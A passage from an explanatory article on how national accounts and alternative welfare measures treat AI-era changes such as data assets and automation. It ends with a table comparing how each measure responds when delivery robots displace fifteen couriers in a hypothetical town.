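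Governments resumed talks on the proposal in November 2026, aiming to pass a General Assembly resolution. Some want no headline figure, some want a few, and others want one composite index.

### What the new national accounts change

The *System of National Accounts 2025* gives more weight to net domestic product and also makes some of the AI economy easier to see. Coyle and Poquiz explain that it lists AI as a separate type of software and treats data as an asset. A company that builds a dataset for its own use is therefore investing, and statisticians value the investment at what the dataset cost to make.

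Cost can be a poor guide to the value of data. If a new AI model creates a profitable use for old customer records, those records become more valuable even though the company has spent nothing more on them. Coyle had hoped for larger changes to how the accounts treat such assets, and calls the revision "very incremental".

The target date for full implementation is 2030, and the United Nations expert group expects many countries to struggle to meet it. Even after full implementation, free digital services and leisure will remain largely outside the main accounts.

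### Keeping GDP as a measure of production

Statisticians can address GDP's shortcomings as a welfare measure without changing what it measures. Dynan and Sheiner recommend keeping its current definition, improving the price indexes and publishing broader measures of welfare alongside it. Nordhaus and Tobin also saw their measure as an addition to the national accounts, which they considered indispensable for forecasting and short-run policy.

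Governments need to know how much the economy produces for sale because they tax it, and because employment often falls when production does. Suppose the town replaced GDP with a total that valued leisure at the old wage. If people who made $600,000 of goods a year stopped working and gained free time valued at $600,000, the total would stay the same, and the mayor would get no warning that tax revenue was about to drop. As with the two women who worked shorter hours, the total would not show whether these people had chosen to stop.

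Publishing the figures separately avoids both mistakes. Real GDP would show the lost production, time-use surveys would show the extra free hours, and employment surveys would show how many people wanted work. A welfare estimate could then combine these figures, with the value assigned to leisure stated explicitly.

The drawback is that people may keep looking only at GDP. The expert group notes that earlier alternatives had little political influence, partly because GDP is a single familiar number that governments have written into laws and financial rules. That is a reason to make a welfare measure simple and publish it often, but not to add uncertain values for leisure and life expectancy to GDP, which people use to track production.

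The table below applies each measure to three cases in the delivery town. In all three, robots have made deliveries cheaper, and statisticians record the price cut. In the first case, the couriers move to equally good jobs. In the second, they happily stop working, and households use what they save on deliveries to keep paying them their old wages. In the third, they want work but can't find it, and nobody compensates them. Several entries give only the direction of change, because fifteen couriers are too few to affect most national statistics.

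| Measure | Couriers move to other jobs | Couriers take paid-for leisure | Couriers become unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | No change | Down 1.2% | Down 1.2% |
| Real GDP | Up 1.2% | No change | No change |
| GDP-B and expanded GDP | About the same as real GDP, since deliveries are neither free nor more useful | About the same as real GDP | About the same as real GDP |
| Nordhaus and Tobin | Up | Up by the value of 30,000 hours of leisure | Up if the lost hours count as leisure, otherwise no change |
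| Jones and Klenow | Up | Up | Up, unless the couriers' consumption collapses |
| Genuine Progress Indicator | Up | Little change, or up if the version used includes leisure | Down, because of underemployment and inequality |
| Trammell and Jones | Up in theory, but too little to detect | Up in theory, but too little to detect | Unclear in theory, and too small to detect |
| Average life satisfaction | Little change | Little change, or slightly up | Slightly down, with a large fall for the couriers |
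| United Nations dashboard | Disposable income up | Disposable income unchanged after inflation, and no indicator for the extra leisure | Disposable income unchanged after inflation, unemployment and inequality up, life satisfaction slightly down |
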